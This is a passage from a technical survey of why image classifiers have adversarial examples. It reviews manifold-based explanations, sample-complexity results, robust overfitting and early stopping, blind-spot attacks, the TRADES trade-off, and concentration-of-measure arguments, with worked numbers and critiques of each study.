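At low codimension, the attack moves inputs off the manifold clearly more than random changes would. At high codimension, which resembles the case of images, almost every direction leads off the manifold, and this difference disappears. We should therefore expect any small change to a natural image to be nearly perpendicular to the manifold, whether or not it is adversarial.

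### Errors on a known manifold

If leaving the manifold were the whole explanation, a network that is accurate on natural data should have no adversarial examples on the manifold. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known as *Adversarial Spheres*, using data whose distribution they knew exactly. The two classes were concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on another 20 million.

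They then ran PGD with a different projection, rescaling the point after each step to its original distance from the centre. This kept the point on its sphere and preserved its label. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

A simpler network shows how this can happen. It computes

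α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

where z is a rotated version of the input, and assigns the point to the inner sphere if the sum is below 1. The network is perfect if every α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 values were outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. A random point spreads its length over all 500 directions, so values that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can slide the point along the sphere until most of its length lies in directions where α is too high. With 50 million training points, every α was in the correct range and the adversarial examples disappeared.

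These errors are avoidable on this data, since *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest number of samples. The spheres experiment refutes the claim that adversarial examples always lie off the manifold, but the spheres are a poor model of photographs. Each sphere has 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, so only one direction leads off it, whereas thousands lead off the manifold of natural images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also object that the spheres were under-sampled, and show that a network can classify a manifold perfectly and still have adversarial examples near it.

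The number of dimensions matters too. Gilmer and colleagues found no errors when the space had fewer than 100 dimensions, and estimates of the number of dimensions for a class of natural images are closer to 20. They also proved that on a sphere, for any fixed error rate, most points lie close to an error, but their check on MNIST suggests that real data are less constrained. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3 from the images, while a hypothetical set of errors constructed for the check covered 1% of the data and was 6.59 away on average.

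### Separating on-manifold from off-manifold examples

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) argued that the two kinds of adversarial example have different causes. They built a dataset called FONTS by taking the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them. Because they knew how each image was made, they could find the nearest point on the manifold to any altered image. For EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, they approximated the manifold near each image from its 50 nearest neighbours.

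Ordinary PGD examples were about as far from the manifold as from the original image, so they had left it almost perpendicularly. Small random changes would do the same, because a FONTS image has 784 pixels but only six transformation settings can vary once the letter and typeface are fixed. The part of such a change perpendicular to the manifold would typically be more than 99% as long as the whole change.

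The comparison with on-manifold attacks is more informative. For these attacks, Stutz and colleagues altered the settings used to generate an image, rather than altering its pixels directly, and generated a new image from them. For datasets without known settings, they trained a separate generative model for each class. The resulting changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8, are meaningful to a person. An altered image counts as an on-manifold adversarial example only if its original label is still the most probable one.

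Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the number of images grew and test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success of ordinary attacks barely changed, except against adversarially trained networks. They concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, while robustness to ordinary attacks is a mostly separate property. Training on on-manifold examples reduced test error on FONTS, especially when there were few training images.

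The lack of change under ordinary attacks could partly be a ceiling effect. Stutz and colleagues used ε = 0.3, and MNIST attacks of that size fool an ordinary network almost every time, which leaves little room to see an improvement. They partly address this with a dataset of faces, where the average size of the successful perturbations led to the same conclusion.

### On-manifold attacks on photographs

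The early papers on this view relied on synthetic data and small datasets, as *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) points out. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used PGD to change either the pixels or the internal code from which a generative model produces the image. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

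| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, pixel attack | Accuracy, generative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| Pixel attacks | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| Generative attacks | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| Both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |

Training against one attack gave little or no protection against the other, which supports Stutz and colleagues' distinction. Training against both made the network about as robust to each attack as training against that attack alone did.

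Xiao and colleagues also conclude that on-manifold attacks are more powerful, but these figures are not enough to establish that. The limit on the generative attack applies to the generative model's internal code, and a small change in the code can produce a large change in the image. The generated images may also lie off the true manifold. The quality of the generative model probably also affects clean accuracy. Training on generative attacks raised clean accuracy from 74.72% to 78.10% on ImageNet but lowered it by almost 13 points on CIFAR-10, so the benefit that Stutz and colleagues found on simpler data is not guaranteed on more complex data.

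A second experiment avoids the problem of unequal limits. Xiao and colleagues ranked the directions in image space by how much the training images vary along them, then restricted an ℓ2 attack to either the top 500 or the bottom 500. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 12% accuracy against attacks restricted to the top directions, 22% against attacks restricted to the bottom ones, and 5.27% against attacks that could use every direction.

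Boundary tilting predicts the opposite, since natural images hardly vary in the bottom directions. The result still does not show that the attacks stayed on the manifold. A flat space of 500 dimensions is far larger than a curved manifold of about 20, so an attack can use only the top directions and still produce an unnatural image.

### The set of images a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues offer the newest version of the geometric account. They attribute adversarial examples to the high dimension of a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class, which is the set of images the network confidently assigns to that class. For ordinary networks, this set includes images that look like static. On this account, adversarial examples may lie on or off the data manifold.

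Nobody can list every image in the set, so Salvatore and colleagues sample it as follows:

1. Start from an image of uniform random noise.
2. Compute the gradient of the class's log-probability with respect to the image, and move the image in the direction that raises it.
3. Reset any colour value outside the range 0 to 1 to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network's confidence in the class passes 90%.

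They then estimate the dimension of up to a million such samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The ratio is n if the variance is equal in n directions and zero in the rest, and close to 1 if one direction has nearly all the variance. The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and gives only a lower bound when the dimension is high.

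| CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Samples from an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Samples from the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

The pattern was similar on ImageNet, where an ordinary ResNet-50 had a participation ratio of over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a network that matches images to captions. Its ratio was over 135,000 for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and about the same for a string of meaningless letters.

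### From dimension to distance

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues model the set as a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in a D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 has an average square of 1/6. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d of the dimensions, so each of these adds 1/6 to the squared distance. In the other d dimensions, a random image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part of that distance beyond the ellipsoid's radius counts. With D = 3,072, the first term is about 509 when d = 20 and only 2 when d = 3,060.

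In the simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. This is still much larger than in a real attack, where changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a squared distance of about 3. The model gets the direction of the effect right, but it does not predict adversarial perturbations as small as real ones.

Across the 18 CIFAR-10 networks that showed the correlation between dimension and robust accuracy, the sampler had to move further from random noise to reach a lower-dimensional set, as predicted. Squared distances ranged from near zero to about 600. Distances from natural images were slightly shorter and correlated strongly with those from noise.

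Adversarial training is associated with a much lower measured dimension, although these networks were not trained to reduce it. The samples also start to look natural. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the sets for horses, dogs and deer had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and some of their samples were recognisable animals.

### Cause, correlation and the sampling method

Salvatore and colleagues suggest that networks cannot become robust without a large reduction in this dimension. The correlation does not establish this, because adversarial training might make a network robust in some other way and shrink the set as a side effect. The 18 networks also differ in architecture, training method and amount of data.

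One of their examples suggests that moderate robustness requires little reduction in dimension. A network trained with the fast one-step method of Wong and colleagues had 43.21% robust accuracy, but its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. Most of the improvement from 0% to 71% robust accuracy therefore occurred while the dimension was still in the thousands.

The sampling method raises a more basic problem, because every sample begins as random noise. A million images of uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 on CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 on ImageNet, almost exactly the values for ordinary networks. If a tiny change is enough to make a network confident, the sampler stops while the samples are still essentially noise, with the dimension of noise. Against a robust network, the sampler must move further, and the gradient may push many samples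 towards the same patterns, which lowers the ratio. The measured dimension may therefore largely reflect how far the sampler moved. This also makes the link between dimension and distance weak independent evidence, since both come from the same sampling runs.

Strictly speaking, the set has all 3,072 dimensions for any network whose output changes continuously, unless the set is empty. If such a network is more than 90% confident in an image, a small enough change in any direction keeps the confidence above 90%. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread out, and it can be small when a few directions have much more variance than the rest. With a variance of 50 in one direction and 1/12 in each of the other 3,071, the ratio is only about 37.

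The 90% threshold is also harder for robust networks to meet. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident in natural images, while robust ones are typically 60–70% confident in the test images they classify correctly. A robust network's set for a class therefore excludes many natural images of that class. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a positive constant would change which images pass the threshold without changing the network's decisions or its true robust accuracy.

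There is solid evidence that ordinary networks become confident in almost any class after a small change to almost any noise image, and that robust networks do not. Researchers could check how much the correlation between dimension and robustness depends on the method by starting from natural images and measuring the dimension of each network's high-confidence sets at thresholds matched to its usual confidence. To test for a causal effect, they would need to train networks to shrink these sets without using adversarial examples, and then measure the networks' robust accuracy.

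## The view that the training sample covers too little of the distribution

Adversarial training often succeeds on the training images. The CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues withstands PGD on nearly all of them, but on fewer than half of new images. Another explanation of the gap, then, is that training has already solved the min-max problem for the sample, but the robustness does not carry over to inputs that the sample does not cover.

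### Splitting the robust risk

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, trace the remaining robust risk to two kinds of error. Adversarial optimisation error comes from failing to find the worst perturbation of a given input. Distribution approximation error comes from training on a finite sample instead of the true distribution. Their own subject is language models, but the split applies to any adversarially trained model. We can write the population robust risk as the sum of three terms:

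- the average loss on the sample under the training attack
- the optimisation error, which is the true worst-case loss on the sample minus the loss under the training attack
- the approximation error, which is the worst-case loss on the whole distribution minus the worst-case loss on the sample

Suppose the loss on the sample is 0.10 under the training attack and 0.15 under the worst perturbations, and the population robust risk is 1.60. The optimisation error is 0.05 and the approximation error is 1.45, so a stronger training attack would help very little.

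A network with 100% robust accuracy on its training images also has 100% clean accuracy on them, so its clean-adversarial gap appears only on new images. On test images, that gap equals the network's robust generalisation gap minus its clean generalisation gap.

This description does not fit small networks. Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained 34-layer networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with PGD. Robust accuracy on the training images was 64.19% for the narrowest network and 99.57% for one ten times as wide. The narrowest network lacked the capacity to classify even the training images robustly.

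### Why robustness can need more examples

Schmidt and colleagues prove that robust classification can require far more examples than ordinary classification. In their Gaussian model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = y · θ* + noise

Here θ* is an unknown d-dimensional vector with Euclidean norm √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. Each entry has normal noise with standard deviation σ, which may be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4). When d is large and σ is near this limit, any single entry carries almost no information about the label.

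One example is still enough for high clean accuracy. The learner uses w = y · x as the weights and labels a new input by the sign of w·x. The slight agreements between the training input and the new input add up to about d, while the noise mostly cancels and contributes about σ²√d, which is a small fraction of d if the constant is small.

An ℓ∞ attacker lowers the margin of any linear classifier by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), a sum in which the noise in the weights no longer cancels. With one example, a typical weight has size σ, so the attack removes roughly εσd from a margin of d. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in the weights to σ/√n. The learner therefore needs on the order of ε²σ² examples, a number that grows as ε²√d.

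For example, let d = 1,000,000, σ² = 250, ε = 0.5, and every entry of θ* be 1 or −1. Normal approximations give the following accuracies for the averaged weights.

| Examples averaged | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.99% | 0% |
| 40 | over 99.99% | about 4% |
| 50 | over 99.99% | about 70% |
| 60 | over 99.99% | over 99% |

With four times as many dimensions, and σ² doubled to keep pace with √d, the same change would happen at around 100 examples.

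A cleverer algorithm could not avoid this growth. When the entries of θ* are themselves random draws from a normal distribution, Schmidt and colleagues show that every algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half if n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d. The proof runs as follows:

1. After seeing n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ* is a list z, which is the sample average shrunk towards zero. If the examples are few and noisy, every entry of z is small.
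2. Given those examples, a new positive input is normally distributed around z, and a new negative input around −z, with the same spread.
3. If no entry of z is larger than ε, the attacker may subtract z from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero.
4. No classifier can tell the two classes apart, so it gets half of the inputs wrong on average.

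The attacker in this proof uses only one perturbation per class and needs to know the training sample but not the classifier. The perturbations therefore transfer between all models trained on that sample, which may be another reason why real attacks transfer.

The result depends heavily on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also study inputs whose entries are all exactly 1 or −1, with some entries flipped at random. One example is again enough for high clean accuracy, but here it is also enough for robustness at any ε below 1, because the classifier can undo the attack by rounding each entry back to 1 or −1. A linear classifier cannot round, and still needs many more examples for robustness. MNIST is nearly binary, and adding a thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed for a given robust accuracy. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

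We therefore cannot use the theorem to calculate how many photographs a robust classifier needs. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that bounds on robust generalisation must depend on dimension unless the data have additional structure, and photographs have a lot of it. Schmidt and colleagues provide more direct evidence from an experiment on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images. They trained on random subsets of increasing size and found that clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

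### Robust overfitting and early stopping

A shortage of examples explains why robustness generalises poorly, but not why it gets worse during training. Rice and colleagues found that in PGD training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images peaks shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. It then declines for the rest of training, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. They called this decline robust overfitting. The table gives robust accuracy on test images at its peak and at the end of training.

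| Dataset and limit | Peak | End of training | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 points |

On CIFAR-10, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports much milder overfitting when the attack size ε is 2/255 than when it is larger. This fits the Gaussian model, in which the number of examples needed grows with ε².

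The remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and kept the version of the network that was most robust on them. Its robust accuracy on the test set was 53.1%, almost the same as the 53.3% they got by using the test set to choose the version.

Early stopping also changed the ranking of methods. TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial advance over PGD training. PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same architecture and 20-step attack. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of its schedule, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. They concluded that early stopping alone could match virtually all of the recent improvements on PGD training, which means that much of the apparent progress from new training objectives came from when researchers stopped training.

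Standard remedies for overfitting did worse than early stopping. Penalizing large weights, masking random patches of the images, and blending pairs of images gave final robust accuracies between 44.8% and 51.2%. Smoother learning-rate schedules lowered peak robust accuracy and still led to overfitting. Wider networks were more robust both at their peak and at the end of training, but at every width robust accuracy dropped from the peak to the end. Only extra unlabelled images, combined with early stopping, clearly improved on early stopping alone.

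Robust overfitting is a small part of the problem. On CIFAR-10, early stopping recovers 8 points of robust accuracy, but the network at its best checkpoint still misclassifies 43% of test images under attack. Some papers use "robust overfitting" for the whole robust generalisation gap, which hides this difference.

### Attacks that become harder to learn from

Tian and Mao connect the decline to their finding that the induced distribution becomes harder to learn as PGD training goes on. Tian (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, a doctoral thesis, repeated their experiment with a smaller network on CIFAR-10. The fresh networks, which faced no attacks during training, all fitted their training images perfectly, but their test errors differed widely:

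| Training and test images | Test error |
|---|---|
| Clean | 4.13% |
| Altered to attack an untrained network | 6.06% |
| Altered to attack a network after 80 epochs of PGD training | 11.38% |
| Altered to attack a network after 200 epochs of PGD training | 24.89% |

Tian and Mao attribute the growing difficulty to what they call local dispersion. For an image x with label y, it is

γ(x, y) = E ‖Q(x + ρ) − Q(x + ρ′)‖²

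where ρ and ρ′ are independent random starts within the perturbation set, and Q gives the image that PGD reaches from each start. If PGD always reaches the same image, the dispersion is zero. If it instead moves each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image up or down by 8/255 at random, the dispersion is 3,072 × 2 × (8/255)², or about 6. The idea is that two similar images, one in the training set and one in the test set, stay similar after an attack with low dispersion. What a network learns from one then helps it with the other.

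They support this idea with a bound. For m training examples, with probability at least 1 − τ,

generalisation gap ≤ (2/√m) · [ β√γ̄ + β√d · ε + B(1 + √(½ log(1/τ))) ]

Here γ̄ is the average local dispersion, B is the largest possible loss, and β limits how fast the loss can change as the image changes. γ̄ is the only attack-specific quantity that changes as the attacked network trains.

The bound is weak support for the explanation. For a single model fixed in advance, a standard concentration inequality already bounds the generalisation gap by the term in B alone, so dispersion is not needed. Tian's thesis states the bound for all models in a class, which cannot be true unless the class's flexibility is limited. Suppose ε and the dispersion are negligible and the images are far apart. A flexible class can include a model with no loss on 10,000 training images and a loss of B on nearly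 all others. Its generalisation gap is almost B, but at τ = 0.05 the bound allows only about 0.04B.

The measurements are more persuasive. During PGD training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, local dispersion rose along with the test error of the fresh networks. Meanwhile, the directions of the alterations spread out, but the altered images moved closer to the originals on average, so larger alterations cannot explain the rise in error. Tian and Mao conjecture that the decision boundary becomes more twisted as the network memorises altered training images, so that attacks from neighbouring points point in different directions. The thesis leaves the cause of the rising dispersion open.

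In a separate analysis, Tian suspects that the sign function in PGD contributes to the robust generalisation gap. If one entry of the gradient changes from −0.001 to 0.001, PGD reverses its whole step for that colour value, so a tiny change in the weights can produce a very different attack. Tian derives a bound on the gap that shrinks to zero as the number of examples grows if the attack is smoother, but not if it is PGD with the sign function. As Tian acknowledges, this does not prove that the gap itself fails to shrink. The thesis also reports robust overfitting when both training and testing use only three PGD steps, so robust overfitting does not require a nearly exact inner maximisation.

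Other explanations of robust overfitting conflict. Tian and Mao point to one paper that attributes it to fitting examples with a large adversarial loss and another that attributes it to fitting examples with a small one. They also note that the proposed remedies improve robust accuracy by only a few points, which may mean that robust overfitting has several causes.

### Why clean accuracy survives

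Adversarially trained networks usually classify more than 80% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, although a network that merely memorised its training images should do badly on them. Li and Li use a simple construction to explain how a network can memorise its training images and still be accurate on clean test images. They start with an ordinary classifier that is accurate on clean images but not robust. Within distance ε of each training image, they replace the classifier's answer with that image's correct label, and they leave its other answers unchanged. The new classifier withstands every allowed attack on the training images and remains accurate on clean test images, but it is as vulnerable as before to attacks on test images.

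Li and Li prove that a ReLU network needs only about N × D more parameters than the ordinary classifier to form this patchwork, where N is the number of training images and D is their dimension. But for some distributions, a classifier that is robust on new images needs a number of parameters that grows exponentially with D, even when the classes are more than 2ε apart. This is a worst-case result, and nobody has shown that it applies to photographs.

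They also analyse how training could arrive at such a solution. In their model, each input has one patch with a signal for the class and other patches with random noise. A two-layer network learns part of the signal, almost stops learning it, and then memorises the noise in each training input to resist the attacks. In a simulation with 20 training inputs, the network had 100% robust accuracy on them. On new inputs, it had 98.5% clean accuracy and 17.5% robust accuracy.

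The simulation is a poor test of whether memorisation causes the failure. The signal has length 10, and the attacker can move the input by 10, which is enough to erase the signal. No classifier could then exceed 50% robust accuracy on new inputs, however many examples it was trained on. The proof uses a slightly weaker attacker, who cannot erase the signal entirely.

Evidence from image networks fits the general picture better. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares networks at their most robust checkpoint and at the end of training. Some test images lost their robustness in between, but the networks still classified the clean versions correctly. The paper concludes that memorised noise reduces the margin around these images without erasing the features that identify them.

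The patchwork classifier also weakens the main argument for this view, which is that high robust accuracy on the training images shows the network can learn robust classification and needs only a better sample. A network can reach that accuracy by memorising a small region around each training image, even if it lacks the capacity to be robust across the whole distribution.

### Blind spots

If poor coverage is the problem, test images far from the training images should be easier to attack. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, tested this on adversarially trained networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. They represented each image by its activations in a late layer of a network and measured its average distance to the five nearest training images. They attacked every test image that the network classified correctly.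 On all three datasets, attacks succeeded more often on more distant images. The trend was similar whether the activations came from an adversarially trained network or an ordinary one.

The correlation is consistent with poor coverage, but it could have another explanation. An unusual or ambiguous image may be both far from the training images and close to the decision boundary, and it would then be easy to attack even if the training sample were much larger.

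Zhang, Chen and colleagues also looked for "blind spots", which are natural-looking inputs that a network classifies correctly but that an attack can still make it misclassify. They lowered the contrast of MNIST digits by multiplying each pixel value, on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, by α, and in some cases brightened the result by adding β. They also multiplied the usual attack limit of ε = 0.3 by α, so that it shrank with the contrast. The last column of the table, calculated from these settings, gives the brightest value, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the attacker can give an originally black pixel.

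| α | β | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Brightest value for a black pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 98.2% | 9.70% | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 98.3% | 15.20% | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 98.4% | 52.30% | 0.34 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 98.4% | 82.45% | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 98.5% | 82.50% | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 98.5% | 95.45% | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 0.51 |

Robustness almost disappeared, although clean accuracy hardly changed. On Fashion-MNIST, a milder change raised the attack success rate from 6.4% to 55.95%, again with no loss of clean accuracy. Networks trained with certified defences, which guarantee robustness only around the training images, had similar blind spots.

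Attack success on MNIST rises steadily with the last column, which suggests that the cause is a brightness threshold in the network's first layer. In this network, from Mądry and colleagues, that layer ignores pixels below the threshold. During training, an attacked black pixel never exceeded 0.30, so a threshold just above that value was enough to filter out the change. When the background is slightly grey, the same attack can push background pixels past the threshold.

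This is still a failure of coverage, because the training digits all had black backgrounds, but distance from the training images does not explain it. The altered digits were only slightly further from the training set than the originals by Zhang, Chen and colleagues' own measure, and the difference was too small to identify them reliably.

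## Whether robustness must cost accuracy on clean inputs

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean inputs, by about 8 percentage points in Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network, and the competing accounts of the clean-adversarial gap disagree about why. One explanation is that photographs contain fragile features carrying information that no robust feature has, in which case every robust classifier must lose some accuracy. Another is that the training sample covers too little of the distribution. If so, the drop should shrink as the sample grows.

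### A distribution that forces the choice

The best-known argument that the loss is unavoidable uses an artificial dataset. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, give each input a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

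Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can shift the mean of that average to −0.03y, and its sign is then correct only 0.1% of the time. The same change barely affects the strong feature, which has size 1.

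Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean error δ has

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. The reasoning is as follows:

1. Take a positive example whose strong feature is correct, and let the attacker shift its weak features. It now has a positive strong feature and weak features typical of the negative class.
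2. A clean negative example whose strong feature is wrong has exactly the same distribution.
3. No classifier can tell these inputs apart, so the more often it labels the clean negative examples correctly, the more often it mislabels the attacked positive ones.
4. Such inputs make up 5% of clean negative examples but 95% of attacked positive ones. Each point of clean error can therefore buy at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

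A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack, so robustness lowers clean accuracy by almost 5 points. More examples would not help, because the bound applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

The argument assumes that the robust feature is sometimes wrong and that fragile features supply the missing information. Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment showed that photographs contain useful fragile features, but not that a classifier needs them to reach 95% accuracy.

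### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, developed TRADES to let designers choose how much clean accuracy to give up. They start from the identity

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the network misclassifies. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that an allowed alteration can push across the decision boundary, so it equals the gap between clean and adversarial accuracy. A network with 85% clean accuracy and 55% robust accuracy has a natural error of 15% and a boundary error of 30%, which add up to a robust error of 45%.

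Training needs smooth losses in place of these error counts. TRADES minimises

E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max_(δ∈Δ) L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

where f(x) is the network's output. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second rewards giving the same answer on the altered image, whether or not that answer is correct. PGD training instead compares the output on the altered image with the correct label. A larger 1/λ puts more weight on robustness, as the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a small network on MNIST show.

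| 1/λ | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 gained about 4 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, while raising it from 1 to 5 gained only about 1. On MNIST, robustness came with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

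With the larger architecture that Mądry and colleagues had used, TRADES at 1/λ = 6 reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under PGD attack, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for PGD training. At 1/λ = 1, TRADES beat PGD training on both measures, with 88.64% and 49.14%. PGD training therefore lost more clean accuracy than its level of robustness required. Rice and colleagues found that early stopping makes PGD training about as robust as TRADES.

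Changing λ shows the trade-off for one training method, not for every possible classifier. Zhang, Xing and colleagues also give an example in which the trade-off is unavoidable. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches every ε. The perfect classifier has no natural error but a robust error of 100%, while a classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% for both. But the attacker can always move the input to a place where the other label is correct. The perfect classifier gives that label, which counts as a mistake under the definition of robust error.

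### Concentration of measure

Another argument for unavoidable limits comes from geometry. On a high-dimensional sphere, any set that covers half the surface lies very close to almost every point. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use it to prove that some classification problems have no robust solution. For inputs on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the proof runs as follows:

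1. Choose a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the sphere. The rest of the sphere is then at least half.
2. The points more than ε away from the rest cover at most √(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the sphere. Only these points can be safe from attack.
3. If the density of the class is never more than V times the uniform density, the share of its inputs that are safe is at most V times that fraction.

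With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the safe points cover at most one part in 7.4 million. If V is 2, almost every input is vulnerable or already misclassified. If V is more than 7.4 million, the theorem guarantees nothing, because the whole class could fit inside the safe region.

Images occupy a cube rather than a sphere, since every colour value lies between 0 and 1. For an ℓ2 attack on the cube, Shafahi and colleagues show that the share of inputs that are misclassified or vulnerable is at least

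1 − U · e^(−2πε²)/(2πε)

where U is the highest density of the class. At the usual limit of ε = 0.5, this is 93% if U = 1. But U = 1 describes uniform static. If each of the 3,072 values could vary over only half its range, U would be at least 2^3072, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18. For an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, it guarantees nothing even when U = 1.

Shafahi and colleagues also show that high dimension alone does not make a problem harder. They enlarge MNIST by replacing each pixel with a b-by-b block of identical pixels. The ℓ2 change needed to defeat every classifier then grows by a factor of b, as does the ℓ2 norm of the image. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool than networks for 56-by-56 MNIST images, although the two have almost the same number of input dimensions. They attribute the difference to the greater complexity of CIFAR-10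 images. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, because the limits depend on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) shows that if the input distribution is concentrated and a classifier's error rate is above zero, nearly all inputs lie close to a misclassified one. For example, if a classifier misclassifies 1% of inputs, concentration implies that at least half of all inputs lie close to an error, and applying the same property again extends this to nearly all of them.

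*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) attributes the difference between these two lines of theory to how they define an adversarial example. Shafahi and colleagues ask whether a small change can move an input out of its class's region, while Mahloujifar and colleagues ask whether it can reach a point where the classifier is wrong. Under the second definition, a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples, so lowering clean error leaves room for more robustness instead of reducing it.

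Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether natural images are concentrated. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated this from image datasets and found that, in most settings, the best robust models were much less robust than concentration allows. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) lowered the estimated minimum adversarial error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 18.1% to 6.3%. Real networks have errors many times larger, so concentration explains little of their vulnerability. The estimate does not show that a classifier with such a low error can be trained. It also ignores labels, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that this makes it a poor guide to the realistic limit.

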